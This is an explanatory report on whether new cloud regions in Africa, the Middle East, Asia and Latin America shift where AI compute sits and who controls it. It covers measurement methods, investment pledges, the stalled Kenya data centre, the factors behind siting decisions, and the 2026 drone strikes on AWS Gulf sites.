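# Do New Cloud Regions in Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America Change Where AI Compute Is and Who Controls It?

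## What is a cloud region, and what does it mean to control AI compute?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet. Customers pay for storage, software or processing time on machines in a data centre that another company runs. A few very large companies, called hyperscalers, do most of this business worldwide. The main American ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and the main Chinese ones are Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. They sell these services from clusters of data centres called cloud regions, and they are now opening or planning regions in parts of Africa, the Middle East, Asia and Latin America that have had little computing capacity for artificial intelligence.

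The new cloud regions raise two questions. The first is whether they change where the world's AI compute is located. AI compute is the capacity of specialised chips to train and run AI models. The second is whether they change who decides how that compute is used. A government can have a data centre full of these chips on its soil and no power to allocate any of them. The two questions are easy to confuse because a data centre inside a country's borders looks like a national possession.

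### From data centre to region

A data centre is one or more buildings with rows of computers, a power supply, cooling and fibre connections. One or more data centres make up an availability zone, and one or more zones make up a region. *Availability Zones*, a technical guide from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that each zone has its own power and networking, so a flood or a failed substation in one should leave the others running. The zones of an AWS region lie up to about 100 kilometres apart. They are far enough apart that one accident is unlikely to hit two of them, but close enough to keep identical copies of a database in both with a delay of a few thousandths of a second.

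Other providers structure their regions differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies that tracks AI chips in public clouds, allows for regions with a single zone and zones with a single data centre, so the term "region" doesn't imply a minimum size.

Customers also buy cloud services by region. AWS requires them to specify a region, shows them only the resources they have in that region, and does not automatically copy those resources to another. Regulators care about this because of data residency rules, which are laws or contract terms that require certain data to stay inside a country. A bank can comply with such a rule by choosing a region in that country, if one exists.

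A developer in São Paulo who wants to rent an AI chip opens an account, picks the São Paulo region and looks through a list of machine types, called instances. Each instance has a fixed combination of processor and memory, and some include one or more AI chips. The list varies by zone. If a suitable instance is offered and her account's quota allows it, she starts the machine, uploads her data and pays until she switches it off, without ever learning which building the machine is in.

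A developer in Nairobi goes through the same steps from farther away. South Africa is the only African country AWS names in its summary of region locations, so on AWS she rents from abroad and her data cross a border whichever region she uses. If the South African region lacks the chip she needs, she tries the Middle East, Europe or the United States. The extra delay matters for a voice assistant but hardly at all for a week-long job.

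Many customers don't rent chips. They send text to a finished model and get an answer back, and the provider chooses which machine runs the model. Some providers let customers limit where that machine can be. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of tools for governing AI models in use, describes a setting in Anthropic's service with two options, the United States or the whole world, and Google's quotas and data residency assurances for individual regions.

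### AI chips, training and inference

AI accelerators are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, and others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. They are expensive and use a lot of power. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's H100 was released in 2022 at $34,000, and an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

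Developers use these chips for two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by processing vast amounts of data for weeks and adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular job. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that large models depend on dense clusters of tightly synchronised chips, and that training concentrates extreme demand for power and cooling over long periods, while inference runs continuously and worldwide. Frontier training therefore favours a few enormous sites, but providers can divide inference among many smaller ones, some of them close to users.

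Most of what a cloud company sells, including website hosting, payroll databases, file storage and email, runs on ordinary processors, so a region can open with hundreds of services and few or no AI chips (accelerators). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports an Oxford count in which 132 of 225 cloud regions had accelerators and 93 did not. The leading AI companies want more chips than they can buy, and a provider with a limited supply has little reason to spread it evenly across regions. The opening of a hyperscaler's region is therefore weak evidence that AI compute has arrived there.

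### Three ways of counting

The simplest method is to record which chip types a provider offers in each place. The OECD does this by querying the providers' public interfaces, zone by zone, and sorting the chips into tiers. It classes Nvidia's H100 as suitable for training, fine-tuning and inference, the A10 for fine-tuning and inference, and the T4 for inference only. It classes the old Tesla P4 as unsuitable for any AI work. Each zone gets the tier of its best chip. The method shows precisely where each chip type is offered, and others can repeat it.

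A zone with one H100 machine gets the same grade as a zone with fifty thousand, because the providers' interfaces do not show how many chips they have installed. The grades also do not distinguish older chips from newer ones within a tier. The A100, released in 2020, shares the top tier with Nvidia's much newer B300, although Epoch AI puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it at 3.9 years. Rental catalogues do not include machines that a company keeps for its own use, and the OECD data do not yet cover Oracle or Huawei.

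Announcements usually give a site's capacity in megawatts, the electrical power it can draw, partly because a company needs a power connection long before it installs a chip. If each AI chip draws 1,000 watts, a megawatt can power at most about a thousand of them, and fewer once cooling and other equipment are included. But the same megawatt may power ordinary servers instead. The amount of computing per megawatt also varies greatly by chip. Nvidia's B200, for example, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100.

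An AI power figure can cover the chips alone or the whole data centre. Epoch AI lists a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts (1,100 megawatts) of power capacity and the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that chips worldwide, equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, draw over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Much of the gap is probably because the lower figure leaves out the overheads of servers and buildings. Anyone who converts an announced megawatt figure into a number of chips has to know whether it includes those overheads.

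The H100-equivalent comes closest to measuring computing power. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI, by the H100's. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) count about 1.5 Trainium2 chips as one H100. The million Trainium2 chips they expected at New Carlisle by January 2026 would equal about 670,000 H100-equivalents, close to the figure above.

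Real work depends on more than peak speed, though. Inference also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Layout matters too. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an Nvidia design that gives the memory-heavy and calculation-heavy phases of inference to separate groups of chips, which gets more use out of the hardware without changing its peak speed.

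Most chip companies do not disclose exact sales, so the totals are estimates. You and colleagues caution that their AMD figures cover chips sold, some of which may not be running yet. Outsiders can rarely get a figure in H100-equivalents, the most informative measure of size, for an individual cloud region.

### Five questions of control

Early research mostly inferred control over AI compute from its location. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) started from the idea that states with AI compute on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI systems. They sorted countries by whether the public clouds there offered chips suited to training, chips suited to inference, or neither. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the same researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguish three levels: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, the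 nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips. A country may do well on one level and badly on another, and they argue that which level matters most depends on what its government wants.

The three-level version is the right starting point, but it groups together everything a provider does, even though one company may own the chips, a second may run them and a third may have priority in using them. Parties other than chip vendors can also interrupt supply. Accounting for both points expands the three levels into five questions.

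The government of the country where the chips are located, the host state, can tax, inspect and regulate the site and, as a last resort, cut its power. International law recognises the state's authority over what happens inside its borders.

*Who owns the chips?* The owner bears the cost, takes the profit and can sell or move the chips. Someone else may use them, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) distinguishes the compute that AI developers use from the compute they own.

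*Who operates them?* A study of data centres outside the United States, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), counts a company as an operator if it runs a data centre's operations or provides cloud services from it, but not if it supplies only money or hardware. The operator controls the machines directly, so it can keep records of use and suspend an account. It also has a home state, the country of its headquarters, and international law lets states claim authority over their own companies' conduct abroad. Lawyers call such a basis for authority outside a state's territory a jurisdictional hook.

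*Who decides which customers and workloads get them?* The operator often decides, through prices and quotas, but a customer with a long contract for most of a site can make much of that decision instead. For example, Anthropic is by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon's own developers have to work with the remaining capacity or build more.

A few companies and governments can stop the supply of new AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines needed to produce them. Governments can refuse export licences, which companies need to ship controlled goods to a given country or customer. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed its policy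 several times. A cloud region that loses its supply keeps working, but its chips become outdated as new generations come out. Some chips still get past the controls, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

A legal claim over a data centre also doesn't guarantee control of it. Richardson and colleagues point out that the host state, the operator's home state and the users' home country may all assert authority over the same data centre. Their ability to obtain data or restrict the use of the chips depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

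### One imagined region

Suppose a cloud region with 30 megawatts of power and 20,000 H100s opens in a coastal country that had no AI chips before. The table gives one plausible set of answers.

| Question | Party | What that party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host government | Tax and inspect the site, regulate the data there, cut the power |
| Ownership | A Canadian pension fund | Sell the chips, or move them when the operator's lease ends |
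| Operation | An American cloud company | Run the machines, keep the records, suspend accounts |
| Allocation | A French AI developer with a five-year contract for nine-tenths of the chips | Choose the workloads, sublet capacity or leave it idle |
| Supply | The United States government | Grant, refuse or attach conditions to licences for the next shipment |

Now the host country's health ministry wants 4,000 of the chips to train a model on hospital records. The cloud company has 2,000 to rent, if no other customer has taken them. The ministry has to persuade the French developer to provide the rest, because the pension fund has already leased out its hardware. The government could pass a law reserving a fifth of the capacity for public use, but the cloud company might then leave, and the US government might refuse to license replacement chips. The US government could exert influence through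 both its export licences and its jurisdiction over the operator, which is an American company.

If the government's own investment fund bought out the Canadians, the state would own the chips, but the ministry would still need the French developer to agree. A world map of AI compute, however, would show the country going from zero to 20,000 H100-equivalents on opening day.

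## What have the cloud companies promised to build, and how much of it exists?

Companies usually announce a cloud region years before they open it. The first document is sometimes a letter of intent, which doesn't oblige either side to spend anything. If the parties agree on terms, binding contracts for land, power and construction follow, then building work, then the delivery of servers. Newspapers report a sum of money at the first step and often report the same sum again later. Richardson and colleagues found reported setbacks at 12% of the 775 projects in their dataset.

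### Commitments by continent

The table lists the main commitments and the sums the companies announced. A dash means there is no separate figure for the country. If the last column gives a date before autumn 2026, the project may have changed since then.

| Continent | Company and country | Sum and period | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | AWS, South Africa and the wider continent | $819m since 2018, $1.5bn more until 2029 | Infrastructure, mainly the Cape Town region | Open since 2020, expanding |
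| | Microsoft, South Africa | $329m | Land, power and water, more capacity in existing regions | Regions open since 2019; expansion announced April 2026 |
| | Microsoft and G42, Kenya | $1bn "initial" | Data centre, local-language AI, training, connectivity | Stalled |
| | Oracle, Kenya | – | Nairobi region in a local company's data centre | Not yet open in mid-November 2026 |
| | Huawei, South Africa and Egypt | – | One region in each country | Opened 2019 and 2024 |
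| Middle East | Microsoft, UAE | $15.2bn, 2023–2029 | Shares in G42, construction, equipment, running costs | Regions open since 2019, expanding |
| | Microsoft, Saudi Arabia | – | Region with three availability zones | Buildings complete in December 2024; opening planned for 2026 |
| | AWS, UAE | $5bn to 2036 | Region | Opened August 2022 |
| | AWS, Saudi Arabia | More than $5.3bn | Region | Announced March 2024; opening planned for 2026 |
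| | Google and the Saudi state investment fund, Saudi Arabia | $10bn, joint | AI hub | Announced 2025; Google's ordinary region opened in 2023 |
| | Oracle, Saudi Arabia | $14bn over ten years | Cloud and AI | Announced May 2025; two regions already open |
| | Huawei, Saudi Arabia | $400m over five years | Riyadh region | Opened September 2023 |
| | Tencent, Saudi Arabia | $150m | First Middle Eastern data centre | Announced February 2025 |
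| Asia | AWS, India | $12.7bn to 2030 | Cloud infrastructure | Two regions open, expanding |
| | Microsoft, India | $17.5bn, 2026–2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training, operations | Announced December 2025; older regions open |
| | Google, India | $15bn, 2026–2030 | AI hub in Visakhapatnam | Announced October 2025 |
| | AWS, Malaysia | $6.2bn to 2038 | Region | Opened August 2024 |
| | Microsoft, Malaysia | $2.2bn, 2024–2028 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training | Region opened 2025 |
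| | Oracle, Malaysia | $6.5bn | Region | Announced October 2024 |
| | Microsoft, Indonesia | $1.7bn, 2024–2028 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training | Region opened 2025 |
| | Tencent, Indonesia | $500m to 2030 | Infrastructure, including a third data centre | Announced 2024; two data centres open |
| | AWS, Thailand | More than $5bn to 2037 | Region | Opened January 2025 |
| | Alibaba, Malaysia and Thailand | – | Additional data centres | Opened 2025 |
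| Latin America | AWS, Brazil | $1.8bn to 2034 | Expansion of the São Paulo region | Open since 2011, expanding |
| | Microsoft, Brazil | $2.7bn, 2024–2027 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training | Announced September 2024; older region open |
| | AWS, Mexico | More than $5bn over 15 years | Region | Opened January 2025 |
| | Microsoft, Mexico | $1.3bn, 2024–2027 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training | Announced September 2024; region open |
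| | Alibaba, Mexico | – | Region | Opened February 2025 |
| | AWS, Chile | More than $4bn over 15 years | Region | Announced May 2025; opening planned for late 2026 |

Much of this exists. The American companies sell cloud services from inside most of the countries listed, though the exceptions include Kenya and Chile for the companies shown. But "open" means only that customers can rent something there. The company may have spent a small part of the sum it promised, and the region may have few or no AI chips.

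Comparing the totals can be misleading because the pledges cover such different periods. In Mexico, AWS has pledged $5 billion over 15 years, or about $330 million a year, while Microsoft has pledged $1.3 billion over three years, or about $430 million a year. AWS's long-term figures also tend to include the cost of both building and running a region.

Some new announcements also repeat old pledges. Malinga (2026), in *AWS puts $2.3bn behind Africa's cloud, AI future*, reports that AWS has invested over $819 million in Africa since 2018 and has committed a further $1.5 billion until 2029. In 2023, AWS said it had invested 15.6 billion rand in South Africa by the end of 2022 and would add about 30 billion by 2029. At around 19 rand to the dollar, these are nearly the same two sums, with the same end date, so the $2.3 billion reported in September 2026 is probably the 2023 pledge converted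 to dollars.

Adding up Microsoft's announcements for South Africa may also count the same money twice. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a $329 million plan in April 2026. In March 2025, Microsoft had already promised South Africa 5.4 billion rand by the end of 2027, which is the same amount at 16.4 rand to the dollar.

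Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent announce investment sums for individual countries less often than the American companies do, and the amounts are small. Alibaba's largest figure, 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years from 2025, covers cloud and AI infrastructure in China and all other countries combined. But the Chinese companies have opened regions in many of the same countries as the Americans, so comparing announced dollars probably understates their presence.

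### Microsoft's $15.2 billion for the UAE

Few companies publish enough detail for an outsider to break down a headline figure. Microsoft did so in November 2025 for its investment in the United Arab Emirates, separating what it expected to have spent by the end of 2025 from what it plans to spend between 2026 and 2029.

| Billions of dollars | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
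| Shares in G42 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 | 10% |
| Capital spending on data centres | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10.1 | 66% |
| Running costs | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 24% |
| Total | 7.3 | 7.9 | 15.2 | 100% |

The money in the first line bought Microsoft a stake in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the Emirati state. G42 can spend it on data centres, at home or abroad, or on anything else, so the investment doesn't necessarily add any servers.

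Capital spending, which pays for land, buildings, power equipment and computers, is the part that adds capacity. At $10.1 billion, it is about two thirds of the total. Not all of it stays in the UAE, although Microsoft describes the whole sum as money it is spending there. The GPUs are American exports, and much of what Microsoft pays for them goes to Nvidia.

Running costs are local operating expenses plus the cost of goods sold, which is the direct cost of providing a service. They keep a data centre working but don't enlarge it. Any company with customers in the UAE would have some.

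Microsoft had also already spent, or was about to spend, nearly half of the $15.2 billion when it published the figure. It planned to spend $5.5 billion on new construction and equipment over four years. That smaller figure is a better starting point for estimating how much AI compute will be added, but the estimate also depends on how much of the money will go on AI chips.

### From licences to chips

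Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE under licences from the Biden administration, in a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved licences, with security conditions, for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, which would bring the total to 81,900.

Converting this total to H100-equivalents makes it comparable with other figures. An A100 can perform at most about 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 about 1,979 trillion, so one H100 equals roughly 3.17 A100s by this measure. The 81,900 A100-equivalents are therefore about 25,800 H100-equivalents. About 6,800 of these were in the country by November 2025, and the newer licences allowed Microsoft to ship the other 19,000.

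This conversion assumes that Microsoft counted A100-equivalents by peak arithmetic speed, as US export rules do, though its statement doesn't give the method. If it had counted by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, an H100 would equal only about 1.6 A100s and the total would be nearer 50,000. The lower figure, based on arithmetic speed, is much more likely because the numbers come from export licences.

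The number of physical chips is smaller still, because Microsoft says it will use Nvidia's GB300 GPUs for the second batch. Each does seven or eight times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an A100, so about 8,000 of them would use up the allowance of 60,400 A100 equivalents.

At the H100's launch price of $34,000, 26,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $900 million, less than a tenth of the $10.1 billion in capital spending. Servers, networking, buildings and power supply might triple that cost, but most of the money would still be left. Some of the rest presumably pays for ordinary cloud computing. Microsoft may also be constructing buildings before it has the chips to fill them, or counting on licences it didn't yet have in November 2025. In any of these cases, the investment figure is a poor guide to how much AI compute Microsoft could legally install at the time.

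Twenty-six thousand H100-equivalents is a lot for a country of about ten million people, but Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, has roughly 27 times as many.

### The same sums against worldwide spending

The companies' regional commitments can be compared with their worldwide capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects spending forecasts from the four largest American spenders. In October 2026 Amazon expected to spend $220 billion over the year, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Meta builds for its own services and rents out little, so it has no cloud regions in the table above.

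The total is between $720 billion and $740 billion, which is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the figure for five companies at up to $828 billion. In the third quarter alone, the four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

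Microsoft's capital spending of $170 billion a year comes to about $470 million a day. The $5.5 billion it plans to spend in the UAE between 2026 and 2029 equals about 12 days of that spending, and the $329 million for South Africa equals about 17 hours. AWS's $1.5 billion for Africa until 2029 equals two and a half days of Amazon's capital spending, which also covers warehouses and delivery vehicles.

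Comparing annual spending is fairer. The table gives a period for Microsoft's commitments in India, the UAE, Brazil, Malaysia, Indonesia and Mexico. Spread evenly over those periods, and counting only the years from 2026 for the UAE, they come to about $8.7 billion a year, half of it in India. That is 5% of Microsoft's worldwide capital spending in 2026, but the true share is lower because the $8.7 billion includes training programmes and running costs.

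The proportion is smaller for AWS. Its plans for Malaysia, Thailand, Mexico and Chile total just over $20 billion, but each runs for roughly 15 years, so together they average about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of Amazon's 2026 total. Google's Indian hub is the second-largest project in the table by yearly spending, after Microsoft's Indian programme. Its $3 billion a year is about 1.5% of what Google expects to spend in 2026.

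These percentages leave out some construction, because hyperscalers often lease data centres that other companies build, and the developer's spending on land and concrete doesn't appear as construction in the hyperscaler's accounts. Microsoft leases on a large scale, and in October it cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A local developer may therefore add more to a country's capacity than the cloud company's pledge suggests. But leasing is also common in the United States, so it is unlikely to reverse the comparison.

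### The Kenyan project

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced what they called the largest private digital investment in Kenya's history. Two and a half years later, its main part, a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria in the Rift Valley, has not been built.

EcoCloud, a Kenyan data centre company, broke ground on its own project at Olkaria in 2023, before Microsoft joined, with 24 megawatts of computing capacity in the first phase. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya* reports that G42 joined EcoCloud in March 2024 and that the plan grew to 100 megawatts, expandable to 1 gigawatt. The Office of the President of Kenya described the 100 megawatts as an initial facility that the partners would expand over the years.

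Microsoft joined the project two months later, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. The announcement, which G42 published, commits the companies to less than the headlines suggested. G42 would "lead the arrangement" of an initial $1 billion, together with Microsoft and others, so G42 still had to raise the money, and Microsoft promised no sum of its own. The $1 billion was to pay for the whole package, including the data centre, AI models in Swahili and English, an innovation lab and internet connections. The parties were to sign a letter of intent. Microsoft's new East Africa cloud region would open within 24 months of the "definitive agreements", for which the announcement gave no date.

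The Kenyan government was to be a customer from the start and agreed to adopt a "cloud-first" policy, which encourages ministries and state companies to move their computing to the cloud. The announcement didn't say how much capacity the state would buy.

Kenya's technology ministry asked the National Treasury to release funding, but the Treasury did not approve it, according to Kenyan officials who spoke to Semafor. By August 2025, when officials met Microsoft executives, the data centre was clearly going to miss its target of May 2026. In September, Semafor reported that the developers had not yet broken ground.

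Two explanations came out in the spring of 2026. Ruto gave the first in late April, when he told a meeting in Nairobi that the data centre would need a third of Kenya's installed capacity of about 3,000 megawatts, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" to switch it on. Kenya's grid is under strain. Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns* reports that peak demand passed 3,000 megawatts in 2025, only slightly below what the country's power stations can produce. Ruto also said that Kenya was cutting power to some users every evening between five and ten.

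But a third of 3,000 megawatts is 1 gigawatt, the size of the finished campus. The first phase of 100 megawatts would have taken about 3%. Even that would be hard to supply on a grid with almost nothing to spare in the evening, but one new geothermal plant could solve the problem. Ruto also had a reason to emphasise the larger number, because he was arguing for a $38 billion programme of power stations and other infrastructure. Power shortages explain why Kenya can't have a gigawatt campus soon, but they don't fully explain why nobody has started on the first 100 megawatts.

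The second explanation is about money. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), people familiar with the talks said the two companies wanted the Kenyan government to promise to buy a set amount of computing capacity each year. The talks broke down when the government couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted.

Such a promise is called an offtake guarantee. Power station developers often ask for one before they build, since a signed buyer makes it easier to borrow. When the buyer is a government, the guarantee moves the risk of unused capacity from the investor to the taxpayer. If Kenyan ministries used only half of the capacity, the Treasury would still owe the full payment. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* calls the request unusual for a hyperscaler and attributes it to a local market too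 small to justify a $1 billion facility. That is the outlet's own analysis, but it fits the facts. A small market would also explain the Treasury's refusal, since the guarantee would tie up public money for years.

Officials deny that the project is dead. John Tanui, the ministry's principal secretary, said in an interview quoted by Jaiswal (2026) that it was "not failed or withdrawn" and that its scale "still requires some structuring". Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, denied that Ruto had suspended anything. He took the president's remark as a call to raise generating capacity to 10,000 megawatts by 2030, according to *Kenya's Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies* (Lusige, 2026). A smaller version may still be built, as *Microsoft Data Center Delayed in Africa On Payment Agreements* (Ranasinghe, 2026) mentions continuing talks about a 60-megawatt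 project with EcoCloud.

Later reports show no sign of a revival. In August 2026, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) referred to the "suspension" of a flagship Kenyan project. In September, Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, to lead its business in East Africa. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) described the data centre as the company's most stalled project on the continent. As of late 2026, the project is best described as stalled, since neither company has cancelled it.

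Kenya may get an American cloud region anyway. Oracle is planning one in Nairobi and in January 2026 chose iXAfrica, a data centre company in the city, to host it. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that Tanui met an Oracle executive on 13 November to discuss bringing the region online. Oracle will rent space from iXAfrica, which already runs data centres, so the region can open without a new campus in the Rift Valley.

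## What decides where the companies build, and did the war in the Gulf change it?

Cloud companies look for sites with electricity and customers who will pay for the capacity, and the Kenyan project lacked both. They also consider the distance to users, data residency rules, how soon they can get power, and the cost of land, cables and taxes. Another factor is political risk, which has included the risk of air attack since Iranian drones damaged three AWS sites in the Gulf in March 2026.

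### Distance to users

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. The request and the answer each travel the distance between the user and the data centre, so every 100 km of distance adds one millisecond to the round trip. The table shows the resulting delay for a user in Lagos. The last column uses an assumed cable length 50% longer than the straight line, because undersea cables follow coasts.

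| Data centre | Straight-line distance from Lagos | Shortest possible round trip | Round trip with a 50% detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Town | 4,800 km | 48 milliseconds | 72 milliseconds |
| Frankfurt | 4,900 km | 49 milliseconds | 74 milliseconds |
| Virginia | 8,800 km | 88 milliseconds | 132 milliseconds |

Lagos is almost exactly as far from Cape Town as it is from Frankfurt. The difference is probably a little larger by cable, because cables to Europe have to go around the West African bulge, but a Nigerian user gains very little speed just from a cloud region being in Africa.

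The delay is also small compared with the time the model needs. Suppose a model takes half a second to start and then writes a 300-word answer, about 400 tokens (word fragments), at 80 tokens a second. The user waits five and a half seconds for the full text. Running the model in Virginia instead of Cape Town adds 60 milliseconds, or about 1%. Opening a secure connection can take two or three extra round trips, which might raise the difference to 4%. Once the text starts to arrive, distance no longer slows it down, because the server sends each word without waiting for a reply.

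Some uses are more sensitive to delay than others. People in conversation usually leave only about a fifth of a second between turns, so 130 milliseconds of travel time is a serious handicap for a voice assistant. An AI agent that consults a database in Lagos a hundred times from a server in Virginia loses about 13 seconds, which matters little if the job takes half an hour.

Soliman gives distance much more weight in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026), written for the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. He puts the round trip from the Gulf to users in South Asia at 25–40 milliseconds, against 150–200 from the US East Coast, and argues that for inference "response time is the product". The figures are realistic, but saving 110 to 175 milliseconds is decisive only for speech and other quick exchanges.

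He also argues that Frankfurt is too far away to serve the eastern Mediterranean fast enough, so the region needs a closer data centre, but this doesn't fit his own numbers. Cairo is about 2,900 km from Frankfurt, which means a round trip of at least 29 milliseconds, within the range he considers fast for South Asia. Abu Dhabi is only about 500 km closer to Cairo than Frankfurt is. His case is better for East Africa, since Nairobi is roughly 3,400 km from Abu Dhabi and 6,300 km from Frankfurt.

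Distance therefore favours placing some inference near users, but it hardly affects where training happens. Nobody is waiting for an answer while a model trains, and the developer can send the data to the site in advance. A dataset of 100 terabytes takes a little over two hours to cross a 100-gigabit link. Inference can also run far from users. A provider that serves many countries from one large site can keep its chips busier, because demand in one time zone rises as it falls in another, while chips in a small national region may stand idle at night.

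### Residency rules and cables

Data residency rules can give a cloud company a stronger reason to build locally than distance does, because a faster cable doesn't make it lawful to store the data abroad. If a bank must keep its records in the UAE, a cloud company needs a site there to win its business. Governments can also bargain with these rules, as they can with tax breaks. The rules affect inference more than training, because inference handles customers' records every day, while a developer can often train a model on data that no residency rule covers. Even where the rules lead a company to build, it may install only ordinary servers rather than ones designed for AI.

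Cables affect reliability as well as speed. A region with a single international cable loses contact with the rest of the provider's network when that cable breaks, so companies prefer places where several cables land by separate routes. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, a post for the telecoms research firm TeleGeography, says customers have traditionally chosen among regions by three criteria: delay, price and compliance with the law.

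### What a year's delay costs

For large AI data centres, the wait for power probably matters more than any of these. The best available estimate comes from the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a hypothetical 100-megawatt AI data centre and calculates its life cycle value. This is what the data centre would be worth to its owner over twelve years of operation, plus its remaining value at the end, after the costs of construction, chips, electricity, staff and taxes.

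They did this for ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they averaged two cases, one where the data centre waits for a grid connection and one where it starts on its own gas turbines and joins the grid later.

The US site is worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that it would lose under various changes.

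| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543m |
| Electricity price doubles | $441m |
| Six-month delay | $353m |
| State tax incentives end | $338m |
| Three-month delay | $178m |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172m |
| Higher cooling costs in a hot climate | $60m |

A year's delay costs the owner $543 million, which is more than a doubling of the electricity price would cost and about 60% more than the loss of state tax breaks would. The full site brings in nearly $200 million a month, so a year's revenue is over four times the cost of the delay. The owner loses less than a year's revenue because it still earns most of that money later and can also put off some spending, especially on chips, which usually arrive last.

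Power prices matter less than one might expect because electricity costs less than 5% of the US site's revenue. Cheap land and labour matter even less because chips and other computer equipment make up 70–80% of the capital cost and are priced similarly everywhere. A country can compete only on the remaining 20–30%.

The ranking largely follows speed. The UAE comes first, with a value 3.5% higher than the second-place United States. Finland and Canada are next, then India, and Germany is last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it takes 22 months to go from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. An extra year would drop the United States to fifth, while India would rise to second if it were a year faster.

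These results apply only partly to the countries with new cloud regions, because the model includes only the UAE and India among them and does not represent Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The timelines also leave out early planning and land permits, which can take years. The data centre company Colt took six years to go from buying land in Mumbai to operating a 100-megawatt site there.

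The model also largely assumes that there will be customers. Its base case has them using 70% of the capacity at $10 per chip-hour. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that demand matters most, since 5% more revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, more than twice the UAE's advantage over the United States. In Kenya, where Microsoft wanted the government to guarantee demand, a faster grid connection alone would not have made the project profitable.

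### The strikes on AWS

The ranking leaves out the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded by launching missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces.

On the afternoon of 1 March, AWS lost one of the three availability zones in its UAE region. AWS first said that "objects" had struck the data centre, "creating sparks and fire", as quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The fire department cut the power, including the backup generators.

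The redundancy worked at first. The AWS updates collected in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) show that within about three hours most services had shifted their traffic to the other two zones and were recovering. AWS told customers to start replacement machines in those zones.

Then a second UAE zone failed, and on the morning of 2 March a zone in Bahrain also lost power. AWS took nearly 36 hours from its first report to confirm that drones were responsible, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The Stack described the attack as apparently the first of its kind on a hyperscaler's data centre. Drones hit two UAE sites directly, and another landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. Water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage.

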